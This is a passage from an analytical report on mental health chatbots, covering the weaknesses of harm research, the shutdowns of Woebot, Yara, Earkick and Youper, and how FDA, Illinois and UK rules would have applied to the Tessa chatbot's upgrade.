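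The research methods explain much of this. Diel and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on the use of chatbots for mental health support. In 18 of them, researchers sent the chatbots test messages, and in only two did they study conversations with patients. Test messages cannot show how many people receive a bad reply or whether they follow the advice. The one survey in the review suggested that few regular users encountered harmful content. Diel and colleagues looked only for papers about harm and did not grade their quality, so the review cannot settle whether chatbots do more harm than good.

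Chatbot operators hold the conversation logs, and outside researchers cannot count failures without access to them. The large counts for Ash, ChatGPT and Claude all came mainly from people at the companies that run them. That work is valuable, but a company can choose what to study and publish.

Even a complete log ends when the user leaves, and it looks the same whether they left because they had recovered, found a therapist or gone into hospital. If 1,000 people start using a chatbot and six of the 300 still using it a month later have got worse, the operator sees a rate of 2%. If 70 of the 700 who left also got worse, the rate among all 1,000 is 7.6%.

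Trials follow people over time, but few have tested the newer programs. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a review of 160 chatbot studies published between 2020 and 2024. Only 16% of the studies of language-model chatbots tested whether symptoms improved. The blog's claim that nobody is following a group of long-term users is slightly too strong. Diel and colleagues cite a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

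That result shows why simply comparing users with non-users can mislead. If unhappy teenagers are more likely to turn to chatbots, users will be in worse health than non-users even if the chatbots have no effect. An operator could get better evidence by asking new users for permission to contact them after three months, whether or not they are still using the program. This would cost money and require contact details, which many people who confide in a chatbot don't want to give.

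### Why Woebot and Yara closed

Closing a chatbot ends the risk of bad replies but can leave its users without support. Woebot Health told users by email in April 2025 that it would retire its app on 30 June. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), users could download their conversations until then, and the company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July.

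The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. Aguilar (2025) reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that authorisation was a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also given developers no guidance on how to test products based on language models.

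Darcy's explanation is believable, but the FDA does not appear to have forced the app to close. Woebot had been available since 2017, and DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* states that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved its products for adults, adolescents or new mothers. The company probably needed authorisation to sell a chatbot as treatment, as it planned to do with its postnatal depression programme. It had raised more than $100 million, so the cost of authorisation must have looked high compared with what an authorised product could earn. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on a new product that would avoid FDA oversight. The rules therefore seem to have helped push a company with clinician-reviewed scripts towards a less regulated product.

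Some Woebot users had other support. Woebot Health's partners included a children's hospital system and a clinic group whose patients used the app while waiting for an appointment or alongside therapy. In March 2023, the company withdrew the app from users of GroceryAid, a British charity. GroceryAid's *Woebot Update* attributed this to a change in the company's "business focus" and directed users to the charity's own 24-hour helpline. People who used the app on their own had nobody to continue their conversations with, though they could keep a copy of the old ones.

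Yara AI, a much smaller company, closed its generative chatbot in November 2025. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood wrote that AI becomes dangerous when someone truly vulnerable reaches out. He told Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, that nothing alarming had happened on Yara itself. His worries came from outside the company, including from OpenAI's estimate of how many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

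Yara also closed for business reasons. It had only a few thousand users and ran out of money in July. Braidwood said he was reluctant to approach an interested investor while he had these doubts, and that a new Illinois law on AI therapy had made fundraising harder. The safety concerns and the lack of money are hard to separate, since a well-funded company might have kept working on the problem.

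Yara had tried using two modes, one for emotional support and one for moving people towards human help as quickly as possible, but it was difficult to decide when to switch. Braidwood told Lazzaro that current language models are poor at noticing small signs that build up over time. Wysa failed in the same way in Common Sense Media's tests.

Yara left its users a farewell page listing crisis lines, therapist directories and other apps. The page describes these resources as verified in November 2025, but it includes the number of NEDA's eating disorder helpline. NEDA had closed the helpline in 2023, and Common Sense Media says the number is permanently disconnected. The page also recommends Wysa, whose consumer app Common Sense Media rated an unacceptable risk for teenagers six months later.

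### Earkick and Youper

Earkick disappeared from Apple's App Store in April 2026, while Common Sense Media was testing it. Youper disappeared from both major app stores late that month, shortly after the testers had sent all five companies their preliminary findings. The timing suggests a connection to the testing, but neither company publicly explained why its app disappeared, and an app can leave a store for other reasons.

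*People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) had reported the previous autumn that Earkick's chief executive was uneasy because users treated the app as a therapist and it had no suicide-prevention design. The article shows that the company knew about a serious weakness, but not that the weakness led to Earkick's disappearance.

Common Sense Media says that more than three million users lost support without warning or referral to other care. That figure combines the companies' own totals and probably includes many people who had stopped using the apps long before. Removing an app from a store prevents only new downloads, so some installed copies may have kept working for a time. It is unclear what happened to users' mood records and private conversations.

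Losing a chatbot can itself be distressing. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot that shut down. The users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Most users of a self-help app are probably less attached to it, but the people who rely on it most are likely to suffer most when it shuts down.

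A closure can also destroy evidence. Deleting or anonymising conversations protects users' privacy, but researchers then cannot contact those users to find out whether the chatbot harmed them. Before closing, an operator could ask users whether they want to donate their records to a study.

### The rules in late 2026

Whether the FDA regulates a chatbot depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's general wellness policy exempts low-risk products that promote things such as relaxation or self-esteem without claiming to treat an illness. Youper presented its app as scientifically validated, but its store listing also stated that it gave no "diagnostic measurements or treatment advice". A disclaimer like this helps a company present its app as a wellness product, but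 it doesn't keep ill people from using it.

The FDA has begun to consider generative chatbots for treatment. *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), an article from the law firm Orrick, describes a November 2025 meeting where outside advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. They made recommendations on evidence before sale, monitoring afterwards, labelling and use alongside ordinary care. The FDA does not have to follow this advice, which concerned a prescription product for adults, and that is very different from a free app that a 13-year-old can download.

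Under a separate FDA policy, the maker of an AI device can ask the agency to approve a plan that lists future software changes and the tests each must pass. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application, though other significant changes may need one. Such a plan would be a good way to handle an upgrade like Tessa's, but the policy applies only to devices that go through FDA review.

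In August 2025, Illinois became the first state to ban AI tools for therapy, with narrow exceptions, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). Licensed professionals may still use AI for tasks such as administration. The law does not cover publicly available self-help and educational material that doesn't claim to be therapy. California and Nevada have also restricted companies from presenting chatbots as mental health professionals, but Common Sense Media points out that limits on wording do not require a product to be safe.

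Under guidance from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, digital mental health products count as medical devices if they have a medical purpose and do more than very simple tasks. An expert quoted in the 2025 news article *'Sliding into an abyss'* said that freely available tools used outside mental health services are not held to the same standard as clinicians.

The table applies these rules to Tessa's upgrade as if they had all been in force in 2022 and Tessa had been available in both countries.

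| Rule | Would it have covered the upgrade? |
|---|---|
| US medical device law | Possibly, if NEDA and Cass offered Tessa to prevent eating disorders |
| FDA policy on planned changes | Only if Tessa had gone through FDA review, which it does not appear to have done |
| FDA wellness policy | Would probably have exempted Tessa if they offered it only as a course on body image |
| Illinois law | Probably not, if they offered Tessa as self-help and not as therapy |
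| UK device guidance | Possibly, if preventing eating disorders counted as its medical purpose |

The first and third rows could describe the same program. Tessa's makers built and tested it to prevent eating disorders, which sounds like a medical purpose, but NEDA could have offered the same course as help with body image. If Tessa had been classed as a device, it would probably have needed a new review before Cass added generated answers, whereas a wellness product would have needed none.

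A charity that offers a wellness chatbot has to protect its users mainly through its contract with the supplier. The contract can require the supplier to give written notice of every change, provide the results of agreed tests and get the charity's approval before release. It can also require the supplier to give notice before closing the service and to keep a working list of other places to get help.
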